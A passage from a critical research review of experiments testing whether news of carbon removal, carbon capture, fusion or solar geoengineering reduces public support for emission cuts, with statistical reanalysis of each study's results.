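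They surveyed 2,891 Americans through Google Survey, which offered internet users access to paywalled articles in return for answering up to ten questions. Everyone in the main analysis first read a brief introduction to direct air capture. Chance then decided which additional statements they saw:

- On necessity, people read that scientists agree direct air capture is essential for halting warming in time, or that the need for it depends on how fast the world cuts fossil fuel use in the next ten years, or nothing.
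- On timing, people read that direct air capture can remove carbon dioxide from past burning of fossil fuels, or that it can keep future burning from adding to the total, or nothing.

Combining the three options on necessity with the three on timing gave nine groups of about 320 people. Participants then rated their support for large-scale use of direct air capture on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.19, just above the midpoint. When asked to split a budget between direct air capture on one side and renewable energy and energy efficiency on the other, they gave slightly more to renewables and efficiency. Agreement that direct air capture would prolong the use of fossil fuels averaged 3.84, slightly below the midpoint.

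In the overall comparison, the statements changed neither the budget split nor the expectation about fossil fuels. Two of them appeared to reduce support for direct air capture. Support was 0.33 points lower among people who read only that the technology was essential than among people who saw no additional statement, and 0.35 points lower among those who read only about future emissions. Both differences are a little under 0.2 SD. Sloot and Bostrom had expected the second result but predicted that calling the technology essential would raise support.

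Both results are less secure than their p-values suggest, because they depend on the same comparison group. Support averaged 4.50 among people who saw no additional statement and was lower in all eight other groups. Perhaps any additional statement reduced support, or perhaps this group was unusually favourable by chance, which would make every statement look harmful. Averaged over all the timing options, support was 4.18 among people who read that direct air capture was essential and 4.27 among people who read nothing about necessity, a difference of only about 0.05 SD.

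People who expected direct air capture to prolong fossil fuel use also tended to support it more (a correlation of 0.39). Some may have seen prolonged fossil fuel use as an advantage, but acquiescence bias could also explain the correlation, since both questions used a seven-star scale that ran from no or disagree to yes or agree. On the budget question, which had no such scale, people who expected prolonged fossil fuel use gave slightly less to direct air capture (a correlation of −0.06).

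Sloot and Bostrom consider the budget split a more direct test of moral hazard than support for direct air capture. The split forces a choice between direct air capture and emission cuts, but it can't show whether a government would spend less on emission cuts, because a fixed budget rules out additional money for direct air capture. If a government spends 10 billion dollars a year on renewables and then adds 2 billion for direct air capture, the share going to renewables falls from 100 to 83 percent, but the amount stays the same.

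The design is also limited because everyone in the main analysis had been told about direct air capture. The experiment compares ways of describing the technology, so it can't show whether hearing about it at all reduces support for emission cuts. Sloot and Bostrom did have a group of 202 people who read neither the introduction nor any statement, but they left this group out of the main analysis.

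More recent research has focused more on the conditions under which people accept removal. *Public support for novel carbon removal hinges on procedural and distributive fairness*, for example, reports experiments with 10,852 people in six countries on how governments and companies should carry out removal projects. Bellamy, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and communication*, reviewed 75 papers on attitudes to removal published between June 2023 and December 2025. They found that moral hazard had received a smaller share of attention than before and that the evidence on whether it drives attitudes to removal was still mixed.

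### What people expect removal laws to do

Researchers can also study displacement by asking people what they think a removal law would change. Scott-Buechler (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,488 US adults for *Removing carbon, governing deployment*. Respondents generally expected laws enabling removal to reduce the country's fossil fuel use and increase its renewable energy use, and they saw removal as working alongside other climate policies.

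This is evidence against one version of the worry, in which people support carbon removal because they want to go on burning fossil fuels. It is weaker evidence against crowding out, because somebody who expects a removal law to bring more wind and solar power may see less need for a separate law on renewables. To test for crowding out, a researcher would have to describe the removal law to some people and not to others, then ask both groups about renewables policy.

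Some respondents may also have misunderstood carbon removal. When Scott-Buechler asked people to describe its benefits in their own words, cleaner air was the most common answer after jobs, although most removal methods don't necessarily reduce air pollution. Filtering carbon dioxide from the air elsewhere doesn't reduce local pollution the way closing a coal plant does. People who confuse the two may expect a removal law to reduce fossil fuel use because they think it is a law against pollution. Their expectations could change once they learned how the technology works.

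### Six weeks of learning about removal

Reading a few paragraphs in a survey doesn't closely resemble learning about a technology over time. In *Learning increases both acceptability and scrutiny of carbon dioxide removal methods*, Dörpmund, Reiner and colleagues (2025) studied people who took a six-week online course run by AirMiners, a community of people interested in carbon removal. The course covered the role of carbon removal in climate policy, carbon markets, and natural and engineered removal methods.

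The researchers surveyed 366 people before the course and 83 after it, but could match before-and-after answers for only 29. Among those 29, average self-rated familiarity with carbon removal rose from 3.5 to 6.1. They also judged its balance of benefits and risks more favourably after the course. Their perception of the threat from climate change and their support for emission cuts did not change significantly.

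Six weeks of learning had no detectable effect on either measure, but 29 people are too few to provide strong evidence against crowding out. If people's answers before and after the course correlate at 0.7, a typical figure for political attitudes, the true change would have to be about 0.4 SD for a study of this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. That is far larger than the effects at issue in the survey experiments.

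Comparing all 366 people surveyed before the course with all 83 surveyed afterwards gives a different result. Support for emission cuts and worry about climate change were both higher in the second group. However, that group includes only people who finished the course and answered another survey. If less committed participants were more likely to drop out, the averages would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Dörpmund and colleagues themselves advise caution with these comparisons.

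The researchers collected answers between June 2024 and January 2025 without a control group, so they can't separate the effect of the course from that of other events in that period. The participants had also chosen to study carbon removal and leaned further to the left than an earlier American sample. They may represent people who already care about climate change, but the 2017 experiment suggested that conservatives are the group of most concern.

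In written comments, about 30 percent of the 83 people who answered afterwards described greater awareness of risks, such as how long the carbon stays stored and how hard it is to verify. A study using only a short survey text would probably miss this. Learning about removal may therefore make it more acceptable while making it look less like a complete solution. A controlled version of this study, with several hundred people and a comparison course on an unrelated subject, could test whether that combination protects support for emission cuts.

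### Carbon capture and fusion

None of these experiments tested carbon capture at a coal or gas plant. The bioenergy text from 2017 came closest, but it described a form of removal. ClimateXChange's *Public perceptions of carbon capture and storage* (2026) reports that awareness of capture is still low in the United Kingdom and that opinions are ambivalent. News of it could therefore plausibly change people's views.

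Testing for crowding out is harder with carbon capture because capture is itself a way of cutting emissions. If reading about it makes people more supportive of limits on industrial emissions, that may be because they expect factories to meet those limits with capture equipment. The worry is that they will become less willing to replace coal and gas plants with other sources of power. A general index of support for emission cuts could rise even as that willingness fell, so an experiment would have to ask about closing plants or building renewables.

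Nuclear fusion raises a similar problem. It would supply energy without carbon emissions, but commercial fusion power stations don't exist yet, so people might see the promise of fusion as a reason to delay building wind farms. Opinion researchers have mostly studied whether people want fusion. Stankiewicz, Orlando and Bustreo surveyed 19,144 people for *Public acceptance of fusion energy in Europe*, and 53 percent supported expanding fusion after reading about it. In *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*, Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026) studied support for fusion and new kinds of fission reactor using conjoint experiments, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random.

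Few experiments, if any, seem to have tested whether news of a fusion breakthrough changes support for cutting emissions now. A simple one would give all participants the same account of climate change, tell a random half about a recent advance in fusion, and then ask everyone whether they support a carbon tax and new wind farms. It could also vary how soon participants are told to expect fusion power. If people treat fusion as a reason to wait, support for immediate action should fall further when fusion power is promised in ten years than when it is promised in fifty.

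## How the wording and the speaker change the effect

Most of the texts in these surveys described a fix together with its risks and limits, and the 2024 experiment on solar geoengineering used a deliberately balanced text. Company brochures and campaign speeches are seldom so balanced. The small effects found so far may therefore not hold when someone promises that a technology will solve the problem.

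### A complete solution or a partial one

Kaitlin Raimi, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, and three colleagues tested stronger wording in an American experiment published in 2019. One text presented geoengineering as a major solution to climate change, after which "we wouldn't have to do much more". A second presented it as a partial solution, and a third as a disaster.

Support for emission cuts fell among people who read about a major solution. They also worried less about climate change, and the researchers think this explains the fall in support. Reading about a partial solution did not significantly lower support. Support could fall among both conservatives and non-conservatives, and reading about geoengineering did not make conservatives less sceptical about human-caused climate change.

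The disaster text also lowered support for emission cuts. This is evidence against the idea that an alarming fix makes people keener on prevention, because readers who wanted to avoid ever using geoengineering should have become more supportive of cuts. Instead, the text made readers see geoengineering as riskier, and this perception went with lower support. Perhaps some readers think of climate policy as a single package, so disliking one part makes them less supportive of the rest. But the researchers did not randomly assign how risky geoengineering seemed, so something else may explain the link between perceived risk and lower support.

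In the 2025 Resources for the Future podcast episode *Nature vs Unnature Public Perception of Solar Geoengineering with Kaitlin Raimi*, Raimi attributed the different effects of describing solar geoengineering as a major or a partial solution to how little people know about it. Only 15 to 25 percent of people say in surveys that they have heard of it, and even that is probably too high because people tend to exaggerate their knowledge. She thinks newcomers believe whatever they are told first, so they see the technology as a complete solution if someone presents it as one. She gave no figure for the fall in support, and said the wider literature mostly finds null results or very small effects in either direction.

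In Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's summary of the same experiment, reading about geoengineering lowered support under every framing, and only the size and significance of the drop varied. This is compatible with Raimi's interpretation, because a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. But Raimi's interpretation implies that communicators can largely avoid the drop by calling the fix partial, while Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's implies that this may only make the drop smaller.

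As with the worldview groups in the carbon tax vote, a significant result for one text and a nonsignificant result for another don't show that the effects differ. Researchers have to compare the two texts directly to show that the milder wording helps.

However, other evidence supports Raimi's reading. The balanced text in the 2024 experiment lowered support by at most 0.06 SD, if at all. In the large Facebook experiment, messages about geoengineering made little difference except when the researchers used extreme messengers and framings. Moderate descriptions therefore seem to do little harm. Extravagant promises plausibly do more, but there is less evidence for this.

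Wording can also make a fix more attractive without promising that it will achieve more. Raimi described an experiment in which researchers likened solar geoengineering to a volcano and carbon removal to artificial trees. The comparisons made the technologies seem more natural, and people liked them more. People tend to prefer what they consider natural, and volcanoes are familiar even though they are frightening. The experiment shows how easily first impressions of a fix can shift, but liking a fix more doesn't necessarily mean wanting fewer emission cuts.

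### Who says they would slacken

A British experiment offered its readers an even more generous promise. Corner and Pidgeon surveyed 610 people in the summer of 2013, with quotas to match the population. Everyone read a factsheet that described the risks of climate change and presented geoengineering as a third option beside cutting emissions and adapting. It ended with a quotation from "Professor North", an invented atmospheric scientist, and chance decided which of three quotations people saw:

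- In the moral hazard version, he worried that talk of a "Plan B" would distract from emission cuts and give some countries an excuse to avoid them.
- In the opposing version, he was pleased that geoengineering would require no green taxes, no stricter regulation and no changes in behaviour, so people could carry on driving and flying.
- In the control version, he repeated information from the factsheet.

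People found the quotation making the moral hazard argument more convincing than the other two. The choice of quotation accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in how convincing people found it. People who were less sceptical about climate change found the moral hazard quotation more convincing than sceptics did, but the two groups didn't differ reliably in their ratings of the other two.

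These ratings don't show that people expect geoengineering to weaken emission cuts, because both arguments are based on the premise that it would and differ only on whether that is bad. Corner and Pidgeon acknowledge that they could have written a different opposing argument, in which geoengineering coexists with emission cuts. Their participants may have preferred the moral hazard argument because they disliked the idea of giving up on cuts, regardless of how likely they thought that was.

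Participants then rated their agreement with four statements about what geoengineering would do. The table shows how strongly agreement was associated with three personal characteristics, holding age, gender, social group and the other measured characteristics constant. For example, +0.34 means that people one standard deviation (SD) higher on a characteristic agreed 0.34 SD more.

| Statement | Scepticism about climate change | Self-interested values | Concern for others |
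|---|---|---|---|
| I feel less inclined to change my own behaviour | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Other people will be less motivated to change theirs | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.14 |
| Politicians will be less likely to pursue other climate policies | −0.18 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| The risks of climate change must be worse than I thought | −0.27 | +0.22 | +0.08 (not significant) |

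People who valued wealth, power or achievement more often said that they themselves would slacken. Sceptics also said this more often, but were less likely to expect it of others. People who valued the welfare of others expected their neighbours and politicians to slacken, but did not expect to do so themselves. Wealthier social groups were also somewhat more inclined to say they would slacken, which would matter because they tend to have larger carbon footprints.

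A sceptic who agrees with the first statement may have been making little effort anyway. Somebody who never intended to fly less can say that geoengineering makes her less inclined to, meaning only that she doesn't want to. The self-interested respondents are also hard to interpret, because they agreed more both that they would relax and that climate change must be worse than they had thought. They didn't agree more with the statements about neighbours and politicians, as they should have if they simply tended to agree with everything. They may be more willing than other people to say that news affects them personally, in either direction.

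The study cannot show whether learning about geoengineering lowers support for emission cuts, because every group read about it. The statements also did not measure support, since they required people to predict or diagnose their own reactions, which people do badly.

People randomly assigned to read a quotation saying that they could carry on driving and flying were only slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would make less effort, a difference of about 0.11 SD. With roughly 200 people per group, the confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.30. The study is therefore too small to rule out a substantial effect, but it found no sign that readers fully believed the promise.

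The moral hazard quotation had a clearer effect. Agreement that other people would try less hard rose by about 0.2 SD, but participants' answers about themselves and politicians didn't change. Warnings about moral hazard may therefore lead people to expect others to try less hard.

### Party labels on the message

In real debates, people also know something about who is speaking. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (Magistro, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters compared with what the speaker says. The preregistered study surveyed 2,123 registered US voters through the polling firm YouGov in December 2023.

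They used a conjoint experiment, like the study of fusion and new fission reactors, but participants did not choose between proposals. They saw one message at a time, with features that varied at random and independently of each other, and rated it, five times in a row. Each message had a speaker from a liberal or a conservative organisation, who was either a researcher or a podcast host. The speaker made one of three points about solar geoengineering:

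- As a substitute, it could cool the planet without requiring everyone to go on cutting emissions and drastically change their lifestyles.
- As a complement, it could reduce some of the risks of climate change alongside emission cuts, carbon removal and adaptation.
- As a moral hazard, it offered hope, but relying on it could delay or halt urgently needed emission cuts.

To estimate the effect of party, the researchers compared the average rating of messages from the participant's own side with that of messages from the other side. Both sets contain a similar mix of points and occupations, so these can't explain the difference. The researchers also used the same data to estimate the effect of each point, averaged over speakers.

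The main analysis covered 1,828 people who identified with or leaned towards one of the two parties. All ratings were on scales from 0 to 10:

| | Speaker from the other side | Speaker from own side |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the speaker | 3.04 | 4.07 |
| Democrats' trust in the speaker | 4.51 | 5.77 |
| Republicans' support for solar geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 |
| Democrats' support for solar geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 |

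The speaker's party changed trust by more than a point and support for geoengineering by about 0.4 points. What the speaker said made no meaningful difference among Republicans. Among Democrats, it barely affected support for geoengineering, but they had less trust in speakers who called it a substitute (4.83) than in those who called it a complement (5.22) or a moral hazard (5.34). Some listeners seem to trust a speaker less for making an extravagant promise, which fits poorly with Raimi's view that people believe whatever they hear first.

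Magistro and colleagues report that party outweighs framing, but that finding concerns trust in the speaker and support for the fix, neither of which measures crowding out. The relevant question for crowding out is whether the United States should invest mainly in emission cuts, mainly in solar geoengineering, in both, or in neither. Republicans most often answered "neither", and their answers changed little with the speaker or the message.

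The messages changed Democrats' choices only slightly. After the complement message, 25 percent chose emission cuts alone and 65 percent chose both, so 90 percent wanted investment in cuts. After the moral hazard message, the figures were 27 and 62 percent, for a total of 89 percent. The moral hazard message made a few Democrats drop geoengineering but did not increase the share who wanted cuts. The substitute message raised the share who wanted geoengineering alone from about 5 to 7 percent. Even if everyone in that increase would otherwise have wanted cuts, the message crowded out support for cuts among only about two Democrats in a hundred. Democrats were slightly more likely to choose both when the message came from their own side (65 percent) than when it came from the other side (62 percent).

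The substitute message thus had a much smaller effect here than the major-solution text had in Raimi's experiment, and several differences between the studies could explain this. Magistro and colleagues had no group that heard nothing about geoengineering, since everyone first read a short definition. They compared the substitute message with other messages about the same fix, so any effect common to all three would not show up. Their question could also miss a partial shift, because a person who used to want large emission cuts and now wants small ones plus geoengineering could count as choosing both. Raimi's team asked about support for emission policies, which makes a modest drop in support easier to detect.

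The order of the messages may also have mattered, because the same person could read that geoengineering makes emission cuts unnecessary and, a minute later, that it might dangerously delay them. The main patterns remained when the researchers analysed only the first message each person saw. They did not check whether participants had noticed or understood each speaker's point. The party label was hard to miss, because every description named the speaker's political leaning and the party the organisation was aligned with, whereas the point itself took only a sentence or two. A longer and more vivid promise might have had more influence relative to the label.

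After the five messages, everyone read a final one about termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if geoengineering stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide levels were still high. It stated plainly that emission cuts must continue. Support for geoengineering was lower after this message than after the complement message, at 3.48 versus 3.76 among Republicans and 5.62 versus 5.79 among Democrats. Answers to the investment question changed little in either party. Because this message always came last, fatigue or the accumulated effect of the earlier messages could account for some of these differences.

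The speaker may matter more as solar geoengineering becomes more political. In *Not Yet Partisan*, Koski and Manson (2026) describe it as an issue that is not yet fully partisan, and find that cultural worldviews help explain what Americans think of it. Raimi expects it to become partisan quickly. On the Resources for the Future podcast, she pointed to a surge of proposed state bans, mostly or entirely from Republican politicians. Many of these seem to draw on conspiracy theories that the government causes hurricanes. If she is right, surveys from 2023 may already understate how strongly a party label affects opinion of solar geoengineering.

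Other facts about who is involved seem to matter less than political party. Baum, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Like diamonds in the sky?*, gave people media-style reports of geoengineering activities that varied in location, organisation, scale and purpose. These details had a limited effect, though there was some evidence that people preferred universities to start-ups.

### Praise for scientific progress in general

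A promise can also be much vaguer, as news reports often are when they suggest that science is making rapid progress on everything from cancer to the climate. Meijers and Rutjens (2014), in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour*, report four experiments in which praise for science left people less inclined to act to protect the environment than an article that questioned its progress.

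Their explanation is that people dislike feeling that the world is random. They can relieve that feeling by taking control themselves or by trusting something else, such as God, a government or science, to keep order. If science seems able to do this, personal action is less necessary. If science seems weaker, people try to restore order through their own behaviour, for example by living sustainably. On this account, a promised fix could reduce effort without changing how dangerous people think climate change is.

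*Start making sense*, a doctoral thesis by Rutjens (2012), includes an earlier version of the paper as a chapter and describes the experiments in detail. The participants were mostly students around 20 years old, and at least 70 percent in each experiment were women. Three of the experiments used two invented news articles. One described rapid progress against HIV and cancer, and climate solutions such as electric cars and floating cities. The other said that progress was real but often too slow, and that electric cars still need energy.

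- In the first experiment, 102 people read one of the articles. Those who read the optimistic one agreed less that randomness rules our lives, by about 0.5 SD.
- In the second, 106 people unscrambled sentences that contained words about either order or disorder. Those who had worked with disorder then expressed more environmentally friendly attitudes and intentions, also by about 0.5 SD.
- In the third, 41 people read one of the articles. The optimistic one led to less environmentally friendly attitudes and intentions, by nearly a full SD. Its readers also chose fewer organic products in an imaginary shopping trip, 1.95 out of six compared with 3.10, but this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).
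- In the fourth, 84 people imagined running a polluting factory and decided how much of the time to pay for its air filters. Readers of the optimistic article chose 70 percent of the time and readers of the sceptical one 83 percent. Among people who had first recalled an event they fully controlled, the figures were 76 and 72 percent, a difference that was not significant.

The last result fits the theory well, because remembering a moment of control should satisfy the need for order, so readers of the sceptical article would no longer need to run the filters for that purpose. The second experiment also supports the theory, because the scrambled sentences did not promise any solution to climate change.

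Readers of the optimistic article in the first experiment had more faith that science could solve climate problems (5.24 compared with 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 7), so they may have concluded that the problem needed less of their help. An article about medical progress alone would test whether this or the need for order explains the effect. If it is the need for order, good news about cancer should also make people less willing to pay for air filters.

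None of the experiments included a neutral article, so the difference between the two groups could arise because praise for science makes people passive, because doubt about science prompts them to act, or both. The paper's title mentions only the first explanation. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* (2014), a summary for general readers, advises communicators not to present science as an unstoppable force. Dropping that praise would change little if most of the effect came from doubt.

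The sample sizes are a more serious weakness. With about 20 people per group, as in the third experiment, the standard error is about 0.31 SD, so only a difference of more than about 0.6 SD can be significant. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, only about one such study in ten would detect it, and its estimate would be at least three times too large. The reported effects of 0.5 to nearly 1 SD are far bigger than almost any in the larger experiments on climate technologies. These estimates are too high unless general praise for science has a much stronger effect than a specific promise to cool the planet, which would be strange.

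Nobody seems to have published a direct replication since. A convincing one would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD. It should include a neutral article and ask about support for climate policy as well as personal habits, since a person who buys fewer organic vegetables may still vote for a carbon tax. Surveys of techno-optimism also suggest that general optimism about technology might weaken precaution. The experiments are a reason to test this, but until they are replicated, they provide little evidence of how large the effect is.

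### New green products

A larger set of experiments only appears to fill this gap. In *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory*, Jia, Tian and Liu (2021) tested how the presentation of new green technology affects concern about the climate and willingness to act among 1,500 Chinese university students. Some read about technology that helps prevent warming, such as an air conditioner that uses less energy. Others read about technology that helps people adapt, such as an air conditioner that still runs well in hotter weather. A third group read about the technology with no mention of the climate.

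The researchers expected a message to reassure people less when it didn't match the way they were thinking. Before reading the article, some students wrote about their lives a year ahead, which was meant to encourage abstract thinking, and others wrote about the next day, which was meant to encourage concrete thinking. The researchers reported that, as predicted, perceived climate risk fell least when abstract thinkers read about prevention and when concrete thinkers read about adaptation.

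In the third experiment, 300 students could earn money by decoding words, and each word reduced a donation to a tree-planting charity unless they did extra unpaid work. The amount lost to the charity measured their actual behaviour, and the paper reports the same pattern again. The published averages match too well, however:

| Frame of mind and article | Change in perceived risk (Experiment 1) | Feeling assured (Experiment 1) | Donation lost, in yuan (Experiment 3) |
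|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, technology only | −2.18 | 3.41 | 8.91 |
| Abstract, prevention | −1.42 | 2.65 | 8.15 |
| Abstract, adaptation | −3.78 | 5.01 | 10.51 |
| Concrete, technology only | −2.62 | 3.85 | 9.35 |
| Concrete, prevention | −4.50 | 5.73 | 11.23 |
| Concrete, adaptation | −1.02 | 2.25 | 7.75 |

In every row, the donation lost is exactly 5.50 more than the figure for feeling assured, although the two columns are supposed to come from different students and measure different things. The figure for feeling assured is always 1.23 minus the change in perceived risk. Students rated how assured they felt on a scale from 1 to 5, yet two of the averages are above 5. The main test statistics are also identical for all three measures. The reported adjusted R-squared values for the donation analysis are 1.454 and 1.563, which is impossible because R-squared is the share of variation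 a model explains and cannot be greater than 1.

Separate samples don't produce such figures. A mistake in preparing the tables might explain them, but as published the results deserve no weight, despite the large sample. Even with sound figures, the study couldn't have tested its basic claim, that news of green technology makes students complacent, because all the students read about a new technology. Jia and colleagues base the claim on a fall in perceived risk between the first and second questionnaires, but without a comparison group they can't tell whether it would have fallen anyway.

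## Experiments with real money, real clicks and group decisions

Survey respondents who support a carbon tax of ten dollars a month don't have to pay it. Those who want to seem responsible, or who have guessed what the researchers are studying, can approve every policy on the list. News of a technological fix might therefore leave their answers unchanged but make them less willing to pay a real bill. It could also lead people to say they will make less effort but then carry on as before.

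Some researchers have therefore given people money to spend, counted their clicks, or had them play games in which a group loses its earnings unless enough members pay for prevention. Real stakes discourage people from pretending, but the behaviour may still be the wrong one to measure. A carbon tax binds everyone, so a person can reasonably want one without privately buying a carbon offset.

### Ten euros to spend on carbon offsets

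Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, gave members of a German online panel 10 euros each in the spring of 2015. Participants could spend any part of it on carbon offsets and keep the rest as credit with the panel. The offsets were certificates that pay for emission cuts elsewhere, for instance by funding renewable energy. Each cost one euro and stood for 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about what a car emits driving from Hamburg to Berlin. Before buying, participants had to correctly answer four questions about an imaginary purchase, so they knew what they were giving up.

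All 658 people in the analysis read about climate change, emission cuts and adaptation. Then 243 read nothing more, 211 read about putting particles in the stratosphere, and 204 read an equally long text about the future climate. Comparisons with the third group show whether any effect comes from reading about the particles or just from reading more about climate change. The team printed the texts in a 2015 working paper with the same title. People who read about the particles learned that they could slow warming much faster than emission cuts, but also that they would need constant renewal, would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and might damage the ozone layer, human health and relations between countries.

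People who read about the particles bought 4.59 offsets on average, compared with 4.00 among those who read nothing more and 4.22 among those who read about the future climate. Neither difference is significant, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about −0.1 to +1.3 offsets for the first and −0.4 to +1.1 for the second. Purchases had an SD of about 4 offsets, so even a fall of 0.4 offsets, the lowest value in either interval, would be only a tenth of an SD.

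Merk and colleagues nevertheless reported that news of the particles increased purchases, based on a statistical model with control variables that estimated the effect at 0.77 offsets (p = 0.011). The paper on the 2024 American experiment criticised this for the same reason as the carbon tax referendum: many of the controls came from questions that people answered after reading the text. The panel already had participants' age, gender and education on file, but the other controls came from new questions. One was whether a research institute's handling of the purchase had influenced people's decision, which they could only answer after buying. Another was how effective they thought offsets were, which was among the strongest predictors of how many they bought.

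Even the unadjusted averages leave out nearly half of the 1,262 people who finished the experiment. The researchers dropped 375 people for finishing in under twelve minutes, 210 for answering "don't know" to a question the model needed, and 19 for giving identical answers throughout. Two of the three groups had more to read, so a hasty participant in those groups could more easily reach twelve minutes. If the text influenced who stayed in the sample, the groups were no longer alike, and the published figures don't show which way that would shift the result.

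The researchers also looked for signs of reassurance among people who thought the particles would work, since they had the best excuse to keep their money. After reading about the particles, these people bought about as many offsets as similar people who had not read about them (p = 0.765). The groups were small and not randomly assigned, but the result does not support the moral hazard argument.

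The money was also a gift, and people may give away a gift more freely than their wages. The experiment is decent evidence that a cautious description of the particles did not make Germans give much less to protect the climate, and weak evidence that it made them give more.

### A climate study that hid its subject

Anyone in the German experiment could tell that it was about climate change. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo wanted to rule out the possibility that participants behave well because they know what a study is about. They advertised theirs as a study of current topics and gave everyone three short texts, two of them on abortion and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The third text differed between groups:

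- 910 people read a paragraph about climate change, followed by one about solar geoengineering with its benefits and risks.
- 678 people read the same paragraph about climate change, followed by one about emission cuts.
- 696 people read about racism.

The preregistered study ran in March 2022 with 2,284 Americans, after the researchers excluded 216 others who failed attention or comprehension checks. Participants closely matched the population on age, gender and ethnicity but were more educated, and 57 percent called themselves liberal.

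Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts. They could keep this money or give some of it to one of three charitable funds, for global poverty, climate change or the long-term future. They also saw links to three real petitions, one on climate action. The researchers counted clicks on the links, not signatures, to protect participants' anonymity.

The researchers measured two other outcomes with ordinary survey questions, which asked about support for a carbon tax and whether participants intended to reduce their own emissions within a year. To encourage honesty, they also asked participants to guess how others would answer, and paid a bonus to those whose own answers were more common than the group had predicted. People tend to underestimate how many others share their view, so in theory a sincere answer has the best chance of winning the bonus.

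The table compares the people who read about solar geoengineering with those who read about racism. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Read about racism | Read about geoengineering | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate fund | 14.8% | 15.4% | +0.6 points (−2.7 to +3.9) |
| Average gift to the climate fund, in pence | 3.16 | 3.40 | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.1) |
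| Clicked the climate petition | 15.8% | 15.3% | −0.4 points (−3.9 to +3.1) |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.71 | −0.08 (−0.18 to +0.01) |
| Intention to reduce emissions (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.25 | −0.03 (−0.15 to +0.09) |

None of the effects is significant. These estimates also adjust for answers people gave at the end of the study, but they barely change without the adjustment, so the German problem doesn't arise here.

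Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo went further and claimed strong evidence that any effect is negligible. They used an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out effects beyond a chosen limit in either direction. All five outcomes passed with a limit of 0.075, which sounds tiny. But this figure is a standardised regression coefficient, meaning the difference between the groups in SDs multiplied by the spread of the variable that records who read the text. That spread is about 0.49 here, so the limit allows a difference of

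0.075 / 0.49 ≈ 0.15 SD.

This is 0.21 points on the carbon tax question and about 5 percentage points for donations, where only 15 percent of people gave to the climate fund. The study therefore excludes large effects, but not effects of the size that other experiments have looked for. Its interval for the carbon tax includes a fall of 0.13 SD, and its interval for donations includes a loss of nearly one in five donors.

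However, people who read about geoengineering had a weaker intention to reduce their own emissions than people who read about emission cuts (average scores of 3.25 and 3.45). The difference is significant even at the strict 0.01 threshold the researchers had set. They had not planned this analysis, and they don't count the difference as moral hazard because the people who read about geoengineering scored about as high as those who read nothing about the climate.

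The gap may exist because the paragraph on emission cuts encouraged people to make some, or because the reminder of climate change did so and the geoengineering paragraph cancelled its effect. A fourth group that read only the climate paragraph would have shown which explanation was right. In either case, when a news report has room for only one remedy, the choice of remedy may affect what readers intend to do.

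The experiment also shows that people's survey answers were only loosely related to their actions. Support for a carbon tax correlated at 0.46 with the intention to reduce emissions, but only at 0.23 with giving to the climate fund and 0.15 with clicking the petition. Part of the reason is statistical, since a yes-or-no act that few people perform can't correlate strongly with a five-point scale. Still, predicting donations from survey answers would often give the wrong result. Donations didn't fall, though, so there is no sign that surveys have missed a large drop in generosity when real money is involved.

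### Likes and sign-ups on Facebook

Thirty pence in an online study is still an artificial situation. Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tested people who didn't know they were in a study at all. A large American environmental organisation, which stayed anonymous, let them place adverts in its name on Facebook. They ran three experiments:

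- In June 2018, about 172,000 users saw an advert inviting them to like the organisation's page, and 1.9 percent did.
- In the spring of 2019, about 91,000 users saw an advert inviting them to sign up for its newsletter, and 1.0 percent did.
- In the same period, about 82,000 users saw nearly identical adverts that asked for a like instead, and 2.6 percent gave one.

The first experiment used pairs of adverts that differed mainly in whether they mentioned solar geoengineering. In one pair, users read either "Can clean technology help address climate change?" or the same question about solar geoengineering, followed by an invitation to promote rational policy. Another pair promised sensible policy, and a third presented clean technology or geoengineering as a fix for rising temperatures. Mentioning geoengineering made no significant difference in any of these pairs.

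The sample is large enough to look for quite small effects. In the biggest target group, about 100,000 people saw an advert from one of these three pairs. Across the three pairs, 1.55 percent liked the page after seeing an advert that mentioned geoengineering, compared with 1.68 percent after seeing one that did not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The result is compatible with no effect, or with a loss of perhaps a tenth of the likes.

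The fourth pair of adverts was much more aggressive. Both used a picture that cast Republican climate policy as the work of madmen. One accused "Big Oil" of still making excuses against climate action, and the other called solar geoengineering its latest excuse. Among users interested in the environment, the share who liked the page was 0.74 percentage points lower for liberals and 0.61 points higher for conservatives with the geoengineering version. Merk and Wagner attribute this mostly to the version without geoengineering, which attracted liberals (3.2 percent liked the page) and put off conservatives (2.3 percent).

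Each of these shifts is less than twice its standard error, if the two versions reached about equal numbers of people. The 1.35-point gap between them is slightly more than twice its standard error, so liberals and conservatives probably did react differently. But this was one of several comparisons, and people were reacting to an insult as much as to a technology.

The newsletter experiment had the least neutral result. One advert simply asked people to support the organisation's work on reducing emissions. Two others made the same request, but first described carbon removal or solar geoengineering and told readers not to be distracted by it. The shares who responded were:

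| Advert | Sign-ups: liberals | Sign-ups: moderates | Sign-ups: conservatives | Likes: liberals | Likes: moderates | Likes: conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% | 2.70% | 2.55% | 3.32% |
| Carbon removal as a distraction | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% | 2.60% | 2.76% | 2.69% |
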